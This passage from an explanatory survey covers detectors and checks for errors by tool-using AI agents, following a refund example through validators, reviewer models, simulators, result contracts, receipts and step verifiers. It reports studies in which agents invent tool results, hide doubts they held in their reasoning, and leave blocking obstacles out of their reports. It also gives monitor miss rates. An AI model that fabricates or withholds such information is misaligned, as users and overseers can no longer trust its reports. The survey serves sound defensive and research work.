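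All these systems defend against attackers, and they mainly check whether a source had the authority to supply a value. An honest mistake can pass that check. In the example with two orders, A-71 came from the shop's own database, which is as trustworthy as A-17's source.

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) comes closer to what the shop needs. Its system, AuthorityFlow, identifies the facts that an argument's value depends on and finds the passage that supports each one. It links the passage to evidence, the evidence to a fact, and the fact to the argument. The intermediate facts are meant to prevent an agent from justifying a value merely because the same string appears somewhere in the context.

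In the refund example, the customer's message supports the fact that the customer wants a refund for order A-17, and that fact supports `order_id="A-17"`. A listing that includes A-71 supports only the fact that the order exists. This method could stop the wrong refund even when both orders belong to the same person. It is less certain than comparing tags because a person or system must interpret the request to decide which facts matter.

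### Review by a second model

A language model can interpret the request and judge requirements that are stated only in prose. Suppose a tool that looks up share prices has an argument called `symbol`, described as a stock ticker. The value "Apple Inc." satisfies the schema because it is a string, but the tool needs "AAPL". *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule-based validator with a helper model that looks for errors like this one.

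On simple calls from BFCL, the rules caught every error of form. As the helper, GPT-4o caught 71% of semantic errors, the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano caught 69%, and Qwen-2.5-7B caught 63%. None of the three rejected a correct argument. The helper's instructions are to accept an argument whenever it is uncertain, which probably explains the lack of false alarms and many of the missed errors.

The published prompt gives this helper the call and the schema but not the user's message. The helper would accept the refund on A-71 because A-71 is a valid order number.

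Reviewers also miss errors that ordinary code would catch. *ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen-Max to check synthetic tool calls for training data. The model agreed with human annotators on 94 of 100 examples. In some of the other six, it had accepted a fractional number where the schema required an integer, which a type check would reject. It had also accepted the name of a geographic location where the tool needed a city, which is harder for code to catch because both are strings.

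The two kinds of check mostly caught different problems in that project. After three repair attempts, 280 examples were still invalid. Of these, 192 had failed only the model's review, 83 had failed only the rules, and 5 had failed both.

Bąba and Chudziak (2026) compared the two directly in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*. They used argument graphs, which are diagrams of how the claims in a text support or attack one another, rather than tool calls. But the defects were structural and resemble those in a tool call: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a reference to something that does not exist, or a loop of claims that support each other. They put 404 such defects into copies of 112 correct graphs and gave each graph to Gemini 3.7 Flash three times.

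| | Ordinary code | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, by type | 100% | 96% to 100% |
| Correct graphs rejected | 0% | 9.8% |
| Correct graphs with different verdicts on repeat | 0% | 6.2% |
| Median time | About 1 millisecond | 2.8 seconds |

The code scored perfectly because it tests exactly the properties that define these defects. The model's recall was almost as good, but it rejected about one in ten correct graphs. An agent with this reviewer would have to redo those graphs, though sometimes the same graph would pass if submitted again.

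Neither method could enforce an unstated requirement. The schema defined the graphs' label for argument type as free text, and when the same model generated its own versions, 24 of the 112 graphs contained labels outside the intended classification. The code had no list to check these labels against, and the reviewer had no criterion for judging them. The fields for which the schema gave a fixed list contained no violations. A developer who can turn a requirement into a fixed list should do that before adding a reviewer.

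### Rehearsing the call in a simulator

Some mistakes become visible only when a call's effects are set beside the task. Gecko lets an agent rehearse with imitation tools before it touches the real ones:

1. The agent's model proposes a call, and the validator returns an error if the call is invalid.
2. A helper model writes a plausible tool response from the schema and the state of the task so far.
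3. The helper updates a written record of that state, for example from "apples in cart: 3" to "apples in cart: 2".
4. A judge model turns the user's request into a checklist and compares the calls and the final state with it.
5. If the attempt fails, the agent's model gets the judge's feedback and starts again from the original state, up to three times.

When an attempt passes, the harness adds the attempt's plan to the user's message, and the agent carries out the task with the real tools. On version 3 of BFCL, this raised GPT-4o's score from 76.9% to 84.6% and GPT-5.5's from 75.6% to 81.1%. On τ²-bench, which tests customer service for a shop and an airline, GPT-5.5's score rose from 85.5% to 87.9%.

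The judge, which compares the outcome with the request, raised the score more than the argument validator did. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, GPT-4o scored 72.0% with the full system, 70.5% without the argument validator, and 61.5% without the judge's feedback. For refunds and similar changes, the judge's instructions require an item that describes the A-71 problem well: "State-changing actions affected only the user-requested scope, and nothing else."

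The judge still makes mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues gave it GPT-4o's solutions with simulated responses, it approved 12.5% of the failed ones and rejected 8.7% of the successful ones. Rehearsal also takes time and money. On simple tasks, allowing three retries increased the average time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1 cent to 2.6 cents.

Imitation tools cannot access the real records. The helper is prompted to invent realistic data when a lookup asks for something missing from the recorded state, so a simulated lookup of A-99 could return an order that does not exist. For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's real tools for lookups and simulated only the tools that change something. A shop would have to do the same, or a refund could pass the rehearsal based on an invented customer.

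The rehearsal also does not block real calls. The agent can depart from the approved plan when it makes the real call, and if no attempt passes, the agent proceeds without a plan. To use Gecko as a safeguard, a developer would need to add code that compares the real call with the approved one.

### Valid calls that nobody wanted

Every check so far inspects a call the agent has proposed, but many failures involve no call or the wrong tool. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. Its benchmark has 2,500 requests in Chinese that need a tool and 500 misleading ones for which the agent should not make the call. GPT-5.2 compared each model's calls with verified answers, and three human reviewers agreed with 94% to 97% of its labels in a sample.

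| Model | Required tool not called | Right tool, wrong arguments | Call that should not have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 17% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 18% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 19% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 21% | 24% |

The two middle columns give shares of the requests that needed a tool, and the last column gives shares of the misleading requests. GPT-5.4 made the fewest argument errors but most often failed to call a needed tool, so an argument checker would miss most of its failures. For all five models, the most common argument errors involved dates and times.

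This method needs the right answer in advance, so it can guide the choice of checks but cannot be used as a check during a run. Xu and colleagues also tried building the benchmark without checking the content of proposed calls and their results. The false-positive rate rose from 0% to 78%, because calls that satisfied the schema and ran without error could still return irrelevant results.

Althoubi describes the same limit for the shell and editing checks, which establish that an action is valid and unambiguous but not that it is the right one. The refund example shows where this limit lies. The table covers two versions of the mistake, and in both the customer asked for a refund on A-17.

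| Check | A-71 is a stranger's order | A-71 is the same customer's other order |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax, schema and existence | Passes | Passes |
| Rule that the order must belong to the customer | Stopped | Passes |
| Search for the number in the customer's message | Stopped | Stopped |
| Search that includes a lookup listing A-71 | Passes | Passes |
| Tracing the number to the order the customer named | Stopped, if the tracing is right | Stopped, if the tracing is right |
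| Reviewer with the call and schema only | Passes | Passes |
| Reviewer that also has the request | Probably stopped | Probably stopped |
| Simulation judged against the request | Probably stopped | Probably stopped |

The ownership rule is the most dependable way to protect strangers, and it requires only one database lookup. Catching a mix-up between a customer's own orders requires comparing the call with the customer's request. This comparison won't catch a mistake in the request itself. If the customer had two orders and typed "A-71" by mistake, the call would match the request, and the shop could find the error only by describing the item and asking the customer to confirm it.

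## Checking what a tool returned and what the agent reports

Checks before a tool call can't catch errors in what the tool returns or what the agent reports, because the call itself may be correct. The tool may return false information that the agent treats as true, as with the outdated record that showed order A-17 as already refunded. The agent may also misreport what the tool returned, or report a result when the tool never ran.

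### How often agents accept false results

A developer might hope that a capable model would spot a false result unaided, at least when it already knows the right answer. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models by altering what three tools returned:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions. A helper model rewrote the search results so that a false answer fitted the surrounding text.
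- **A sub-agent**, meaning a second model that does part of the work. Agents had to summarise three documents, and the sub-agent gave them a five-sentence summary of each without the original text.
- **A code executor**, which runs programs that the agent writes. Agents had to evaluate an arithmetic expression. The test multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a hidden factor, and in half of the problems it also reversed the sign.

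The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the agent's final answer, out of those in which the agent received it. The override rate is the same share for questions that the model can answer correctly without a tool. These are averages over the 14 models:

| Tool | Change to the result | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
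| Search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Number off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Number off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

When the question was who Germany's chancellor is, the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, the unrelated answer was "11", and the invented answer was "Teslan Fengrave". Agents accepted invented answers about three times as often as unrelated ones, presumably because an unfamiliar name, unlike a number, could belong to a new chancellor.

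Some adoption of altered results is reasonable, since a search tool is meant to supply information the model lacks. The override rate excludes questions the model could not answer on its own, and it is still above one half for plausible search results. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" when given the altered pages. In arithmetic, the four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems without running code, but they reported the altered number on about half or more of the problems they could solve. Agents adopted 56% of altered numbers with the correct sign and 15% of those with the wrong sign.

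Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the plausible wrong answer in 49% to 59% of cases. When they had known the right answer, they still adopted the wrong one in 33% to 40% of cases. The margins are wide (14% to 55% for Sonnet 5's override rate) because each model answered each question only once with altered results. The makers also now offer stronger models. Still, these figures don't suggest that the problem is confined to small models.

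The errors also increase when a task has several steps. On tasks where an agent had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, six models averaged more than 98% accuracy when the tools returned correct results. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false results.

### Doubts that never reach the user

An agent may detect a problem and still report the false result. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning behind false answers from two Qwen3 models whose full reasoning is visible. In the arithmetic test, the correct value appeared in the reasoning for 73% of the smaller model's false answers and 64% of the larger model's. None of the smaller model's 355 false answers included a warning to the user, compared with 12 of the larger model's 173. Across all the models, 4.2% of false answers to search and arithmetic tasks included a warning. Most of those warnings came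 from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the share was 1.5%.

A detector that reads the reasoning can therefore catch errors that are invisible in the answer, such as when the agent worked out one number and reported another. But it needs access to the reasoning, and OpenAI and Google supply only summaries. In the arithmetic test, fewer than 1% of the summaries from the two GPT models contained the correct value. Yang and colleagues used the internal activations of three open-weight models to tell true arithmetic results from altered ones almost perfectly. Shifting the activations toward doubt made agents adopt fewer false results, but shifting them too far also lowered accuracy when the results were true.

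On arithmetic tasks, agents adopted 40% of the altered numbers when the code executor returned them, but only about 2% when the same output came from the user. The two situations also differ in other ways, such as whether the agent has a tool to call, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of trust in tools. It does suggest that a test that pastes false text into the prompt can badly underestimate how often an agent will accept the same text from a tool.

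Warning the model helps a little. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompt for six models:

| Added instruction | False search results adopted | False summaries adopted | False calculations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify conflicting results with more calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
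| Tell the user about conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing results with prior knowledge had the largest effect in two of the three columns. It also made agents doubt true results, which lowered their accuracy with genuine search results from 94.2% to 90.9%. The verification instruction barely lowered accuracy, so it is the better default, though agents still adopted 70% of the false search results.

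Verification had little chance of doing better in this set-up, because repeating a search returned the same altered pages and rerunning a program returned the same wrong number. A sum with a known answer would have exposed the fault in the code executor. The hidden factor applied to every number in the output, so 1 + 1 would have returned something other than 2. Developers can run such a test on any tool for which they know some answers in advance.

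### Whether stronger models defer more

Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopt fewer false results. In search, the rate was 79% for the version of Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 66% for the version with 31 billion. There were exceptions, such as in arithmetic, where the larger version of GPT-OSS adopted slightly more than the smaller one.

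Wang and Vemuri (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *When the Tool Decides*. Their agents sorted research papers into 40 subject areas with the help of a graph neural network (GNN), a model that makes predictions about items from the links between them, here citations. The agents' answers matched the GNN's predictions 60% of the time when they ran on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 97% with 3 billion and 98% with 7 billion. The agents could call a second function for a score indicating when the GNN was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the largest agent made only one call, to get the predicted subject.

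Yang and colleagues counted how often agents accepted a result known to be false, and a model that knows more facts can reject more of these results. Wang and Vemuri, whereas, did not alter the GNN's predictions and counted how often the agent agreed with them, right or wrong. The GNN was also better at the task than the agent was without it. Where a paper's neighbours mostly shared its subject, the GNN was right 71% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 42%, and the GNN was ahead elsewhere too, so copying it was sensible on average. When the smallest agent disagreed with the GNN, the agent was mostly wrong, since its accuracy was 12 to 28 points lower.

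Other differences between the studies would have the same effect. Wang and Vemuri told agents in the prompt to consult the tools before answering, and larger models probably follow such instructions more reliably. The Qwen family also seems unusually deferential. With the same instructions in English, Mistral-7B agreed with the GNN on 53% of papers and OLMo-2-7B on 60%, compared with 98% for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest model in the GNN study is also smaller than the smallest open-weight model that Yang and colleagues tested. As very small models get larger, they may become competent at using a tool before they know enough to overrule it.

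Deferring to the GNN made the agent less accurate than it could have been. Picking the best answer for each paper from the GNN-equipped agent, an agent with no tools and an agent that could look up the subjects of neighbouring papers would have raised accuracy with the largest model by 12 to 22 points. No selection rule that Wang and Vemuri tried captured more than about a third of that gain. The available warning signs, such as the GNN's own confidence, did not show reliably enough when the GNN was wrong.

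### What an agent does after rejecting a result

An agent that rejects a bad result needs something better to replace it with. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this by running the same agents in the same loop with true results, misleading results, and no information from the tool. The scores below are out of 100. They measure word overlap with the correct answer for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and the percentage of correct answers for the other tasks.

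| Model and task | True results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fact-checking | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, an agent with a misleading tool did far worse than one whose tool returned nothing. The misleading search results in the table were paragraphs from the wrong pages. When the misleading paragraphs instead came from pages on a closely related subject, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 on HotpotQA, still well below its 22.3 with no results. When only the first search was misleading, its score rose to 39.1, so the damage comes mainly from a tool that keeps returning misleading results.

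Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that repeats a query and accepts the result only if the responses are consistent. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rejected nearly all the misleading results and accepted none, but the agent's answers improved only modestly because the agent then had to rely on its own memory. The filter made Llama-3.1-8B, which had scored just 2.9 on HotpotQA without search results, perform worse. Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it expressed more uncertainty after its first search, so a detector should not count cautious wording as evidence that the agent has allowed for a bad source.

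The shop's agent would have even less knowledge of its own to check the lookup against, because no model has learned from its training whether order A-17 has been refunded. If the agent rejects the lookup's result, it has to consult another record or ask a person.

### Reports of calls that never ran

An agent's report may not match what happened, even when every tool works properly. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted fabricated tool use by 13 models on tasks with simulated tools, such as a weather service and a calendar. The count covers only runs in which no tool had produced any output. The runs came from an experiment on wrong arguments, but a run with no executed call had no argument to corrupt.

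| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with fabricated tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% |
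| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | over 99% | 0.0% |

Each model had 200 runs, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini and GPT-4o, which had 50. The rates are lower bounds, because Gurram's counting rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged. By the judge's count, Gemini 2.0 Flash fabricated in 65.5% of its runs.

Most of these fabrications depended on a rule in the harness:

1. The model writes a request for a tool, such as a weather lookup for Mumbai.
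2. Instead of stopping for the result, it carries on and writes a final answer containing the temperature it expects.
3. The parser gives priority to a final answer wherever it finds one, so it ends the run and never executes the request.

Among the commercial models, 469 runs contained no executed tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same reply. A harness can prevent this by cutting the model off after the request, or by rejecting a final answer that follows an unexecuted request. Model providers' structured tool-calling interface also helps. With it, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 93.5% of runs, up from 61%.

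The table therefore describes how 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, behaved in one harness. A current agent with a standard interface would probably fabricate less often in this way. The simulated tools do not seem to be the cause of the fabrication. Four OpenAI models each ran 80 tasks with both kinds of tools, and the fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

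### Obstacles left out of the report

An agent's report can also mislead by omission. In November 2026, OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compared the two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but in two tests the new ones were more likely to fail to report an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in the coding agent Codex made this much rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception", although the omission misinforms the user whether or not the model meant to conceal anything.

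An omission is easier to find in the trace than in the answer, because every sentence in the answer may be true. The harness can list the failed calls that the agent never repeated successfully and attach that list to the report, whatever the agent has written. This would catch a missing file that produced an error, but not an obstacle that the agent inferred from a successful result, such as a spreadsheet that opened but had no figures for March.

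### Comparing the report with the trace

Several deterministic checks compare tool results and the agent's reports with what the harness recorded. Suppose a customer returning three items asks how much the refund will be. The agent looks up the prices, $12, $15 and $13, and should answer $40.

In a **result contract**, the developer lists every form a tool's result can take. For the price lookup, this might be a positive dollar amount or the message "no such item". The harness checks each result against the list as it arrives and flags anything that doesn't match, such as half a record or an error page. The contract works like an output schema that also covers the tool's error messages.

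The harness extracts each figure from the agent's report and searches for it in the results the agent received during the run. If the figure isn't there, the harness checks whether a simple combination of figures in those results produces it. It flags any figure it can't match either way.

The harness adds up the prices from the tool results and compares the sum with the total in the report. If the prices add up to $40 but the agent wrote $42, the comparison reveals the error.

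**Required calls.** The developer specifies which calls a task needs, here one lookup per item. If the agent looked up only two of the three prices and reported $27, the figures would match the results it had, but the trace would not contain the third lookup.

**Execution receipts.** Gurram cites work by Basu, *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), that uses signed receipts to detect references to tool results that don't exist. In general, a scheme of this type has four steps:

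1. When a tool runs, the harness writes a receipt with the tool's name, the arguments and the result.
2. The harness signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
3. The agent attaches a receipt to each claim in its report that depends on a tool.
4. A checker verifies the signature and compares the claim with the receipt's contents.

A model can't produce a valid signature for a temperature it invented. If the same harness runs the tools and checks the report, it can use its own trace and hardly needs signatures. They become useful when the report goes to another company's system or another agent that cannot see the trace. A signed receipt proves only that a call ran and what it returned, so even the refund on order A-71 would have a valid one.

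How well these checks work depends heavily on their details, especially when they trace figures. Gurram tested a crude version that withheld an answer if any number in it appeared in no tool result. It withheld 62 of GPT-4o-mini's answers. Only 24% of those were wrong, compared with 56% of all the model's answers, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. One reason is that the check mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported figures.

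*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) restricted the check to amounts of money and allowed arithmetic combinations. This version raised no false alarms on 25 correct runs, but in a test that provoked models into inventing figures, it caught only about half of 11 runs with invented inputs. Allowing combinations probably explains some of the misses, because ten prices have 45 pairwise sums and an invented figure can match one of them by chance.

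### How well these checks work

Dubey compared the deterministic checks with a statistical monitor, which learns what normal runs look like and flags runs that differ. Both methods scored the same runs, in which small agents looked up figures and reported a total. Raising a model's temperature setting makes its output more random.

| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught by recomputing totals | 60% | 65% |
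| Failures caught with the required-call check added | 96% | 96% |
| False alarms by the checks | 0 of 63 correct runs | 0 of 38 |
| Failures caught by the monitor | 54% | 40% |
| False alarms by the monitor | 11 of 63 (17%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |

At the lower temperature, which the deployed agent used, the totals check has only slightly better recall than the monitor. Its main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. The required-call check adds the most recall, so the agent must have skipped a step in many of these failures.

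Dubey had written the checks after studying failures in the lower-temperature runs, which gave the checks an unfair advantage on those runs. Dubey therefore froze the checks and collected 120 new runs on different tasks of the same type. Recomputing totals caught 54% of failures, and adding the required-call check raised this to 93%, with no false alarms on the 64 correct runs. The checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only 4 of 8 runs with invented values. On an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, they caught all 110 failures, with no false alarms on the 10 correct runs.

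The checks raised no false alarms in 127 correct runs. This is strong evidence that false alarms are rare on tasks like these, though a true rate of 2% could still produce that result by chance. The tasks also suit the checks unusually well, because each has a total that code can recompute and a set of calls that the developer can list beforehand. A request to find out why sales fell in March, for example, has no such total or list of calls to check against.

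Result contracts apply more widely because they depend on the tool, not the task. In Dubey's data, they flagged none of 1,825 correct runs and caught 46% of test runs with deliberately corrupted content in a tool's results, nearly always within one step. Dubey also wrote a five-line check for runs that end with an empty message or an unexecuted call. In a set of 30 runs, it caught all seven in which an agent had silently given up and raised no false alarms.

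### Reading back the final state

When an agent changes records, the records themselves are the best evidence of what it did. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

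ThinkingBox runs agents on simulated business systems and inspects the records afterwards. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, car insurance, travel, banking and consulting. A run goes as follows:

1. The harness loads a known set of records, here a booking with no special requests and an open support ticket.
2. The agent talks to a simulated customer, who reveals details such as the booking number only when asked, and changes records through its tools.
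3. The harness reads the records directly, without going through the agent.
4. Ordinary code compares them with the expected final state, in which the booking has the request and the ticket is closed with the correct resolution.
5. For requirements about wording, such as telling the guest that a quiet room isn't guaranteed, an LLM judge answers a narrow yes-or-no question.

The test accepts any sequence of calls that leads to the right records. An agent can still pass if it reads the ticket before the booking or repeats a lookup after a network error.

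Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each task. GPT-5.4 did best, passing 65% of its runs. It succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both passed about 38% of their runs, yet Opus succeeded every time on 14% of the tasks and Kimi on 3%. A few successful trials are therefore weak evidence that the next run will succeed, and a business that depends on the outcome needs to check the records after every run.

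Microsoft sorted the failed runs by main cause. In 77.5% of them, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. In another 12.1%, the agent made a change that went through but was wrong, as with the refund on A-71. The agent never attempted the required change in 2.5%, and its final response was faulty in the remaining 7.9%.

A live system has no expected final state prepared in advance, so it has to derive one from the request. For the refund, this would be a $40 refund on order A-17 and no other change. The harness catches the agent's mistake if it looks up the order in the customer's message, because A-17 has no refund. If it looks up the order in the agent's call instead, it finds the $40 refund on A-71 that the agent intended and misses the mistake.

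The harness should also look for changes that nobody requested. If the agent had refunded both orders, a check on A-17 alone would still pass. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the paper on ThinkingBox, credits an earlier benchmark, AppWorld, with tests of this type, which allow different solutions but detect collateral changes. A shop could list every payment the agent made during the conversation and compare it with the request.

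Reading back happens after the money has moved, so it can't replace a check before the call. But it lets the shop discover the error within seconds and contact the recipient, rather than learn of the error from a complaint. For actions that are easy to reverse, such as adding a note to a booking, reading back may be the only check the developer needs.

### Plausible wrong values

All these checks can pass when a tool returns a false value in the right form. Suppose the price lookup returns $51 for the item that cost $15. The result satisfies its contract. The agent reports $51, which the harness can trace to a result, and a total of $76, which is the correct sum of the three figures. The trace contains all the required calls, with valid receipts. If the harness rereads the price from the same database, it gets $51 again.

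According to Dubey, a wrong but well-formed number is, by construction, undetectable from the record of a run, so catching it requires an external reference. That reference could be the customer's till receipt for the price or, for a fact from a web search, a source that did not copy from the first one. A range check offers partial protection without a second source. It could flag any price above that of the most expensive item in the shop, but $51 would probably pass.

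The reference has to be independent of the tool. A second lookup in the same outdated database returns the same outdated record, just as the agents in Yang and colleagues' test got the same altered pages when they repeated a search. Independent references cost money and take time, so developers will usually reserve them for results that lead to a payment or another step that is hard to undo.

When two sources disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the shop's order record lists order A-17 as refunded and the payment provider has no record of the refund, the agent can't reliably choose between them on its own. The developer can decide beforehand which source the agent should trust, and it should be the payment provider's ledger when the question is whether money has moved.

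## Judging individual reasoning steps

Suppose an order arrived 17 days ago, the shop allows refunds for 30 days, and the agent concludes that the refund period is over. The tool calls were correct, the tools returned accurate data, and the agent reported that data faithfully. The mistake is in a sentence of reasoning, so a detector has to judge whether that sentence follows from what came before it.

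A step verifier is a detector that makes this judgement for each step of a run. It can be an LLM judge working from a prompt, or a process reward model, which developers train to score steps. Developers use these scores to reward good steps when training other models, which is where the name comes from. They also use the scores to choose the best of several attempts at a task.

### How a step verifier scores a run

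A step verifier receives the task, the steps so far (including tool calls and their results) and the step to be judged, and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), the verifier predicts a marker word for either a good or a bad step, and the score is the probability it gives to the "good" marker. This verifier, trained for the narrow task of writing software tests, was right on 77% of a set of human-checked steps.

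To judge a whole run, the developer has to combine the step scores. The table shows invented scores for two runs of the refund agent.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Find the order | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Read the delivery date | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Compare it with the refund period | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Decide on the refund | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reply to the customer | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | 0.82 | 0.80 |
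| **Minimum** | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| **Product** | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Run A has a higher average than run B, even though one of its steps is probably wrong and the rest depend on it. Run B has a higher minimum and a higher product. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole run is right. But the product shrinks as runs get longer. A run of 49 steps that each score 0.98 has a product of 0.37, so a threshold that suits short runs would flag most long ones.

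Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, add up the scores instead and subtract a fixed penalty *λ* for each of the *T* steps:

```
run score = (s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_T) − λT
```

Without the penalty, an agent could raise its total by adding unnecessary steps. A sum works for ranking several attempts at one task, but like the average, it can hide a single bad step, so it is a poor way to flag errors.

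### Where the labels come from

A process reward model learns from steps that already have labels. People can provide them, as they did for PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 steps from solutions to maths problems. This is slow and expensive, so many developers estimate the labels by running continuations:

1. Take a solution up to and including the step in question.
2. Have a model finish the task from that point several times.
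3. Compare each final answer with the known correct answer.
4. Label the step as good if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 75%. If the agent correctly notes that 17 days is within the refund period, seven of eight continuations might end in the right decision, so the step counts as good. If it says the period is over, perhaps it notices the mistake and recovers in two of eight continuations, so the step counts as bad.

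These labels measure whether a step leads to success, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A false statement may pass because a strong model often recovers from it, and a weak model may fail after a good step because the rest of the task is too hard. Zhao and colleagues reduce the problem by having an LLM judge examine the tool use in each continuation, and they label a step as bad if its code crashes or its search returns nothing.

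### How well models label agents' steps

Most older test sets for step verifiers cover mathematics. One of them, ProcessBench, scores a verifier on finding the earliest error in a written solution (*GPRM*, 2026). Agents' steps are harder to judge because they also depend on tools, user requests and company policies.

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label the steps of real agents. Five models, ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted 200 tasks in web research, tool use and customer service. This produced 1,000 traces with 8,509 steps. Annotators gave each step one of three labels:

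- **+1** if it was correct and moved the task forward.
- **0** if it was reasonable but had little effect, such as opening a valid web address that turned out to be unavailable.
- **−1** if it was wrong or harmful, such as misreading a result or repeating a failed call unchanged.

Annotators also gave −1 to every later step that depended on a mistake, until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated. For example, if the agent miscounts the refund period and therefore refuses a refund, the refusal gets −1 too, even if it is polite.

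Two annotators labelled each trace and agreed on 89.1% of steps (Cohen's kappa 0.767). They could consult labels from three language models, which may have increased their agreement. A separate group relabelled 100 traces without the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84% of steps, so any effect was probably modest.

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models as judges. "Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it answers.

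| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | Runs with the first error correctly placed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look. About 63% of the steps are labeled +1 in the benchmark's breakdown, so a judge that approved every step would score about 63%. Llama 3.3 70B scored lower than that. The scoring in the last column is also generous, because a judge gets credit for an error-free run if it flags nothing. Even so, the best judge put the first error in the wrong place, missed it, or reported one that didn't exist in about a third of runs.

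Thinking improved Gemini's step labels by 3 points and its ability to locate the first error by 11 points. On the longest quarter of runs, every judge's accuracy in locating the first error fell, by 11 to 22 points. All the judges could read the complete trace, including what happened after each step, which auditors trained for live use cannot see.

Imperfect step labels can still help in choosing between attempts. DeepSeek V3.2, with thinking, picked one of eight runs for each task in a set of GAIA research tasks. Its picks were correct 56.6% of the time when it used only its prediction of overall success, and 64.2% when it also used its step labels. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%.

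### Choosing between two actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets judges an easier task. Each of its 984 test cases contains the history of a run and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. The judge has to pick the correct action, so guessing would score 50%.

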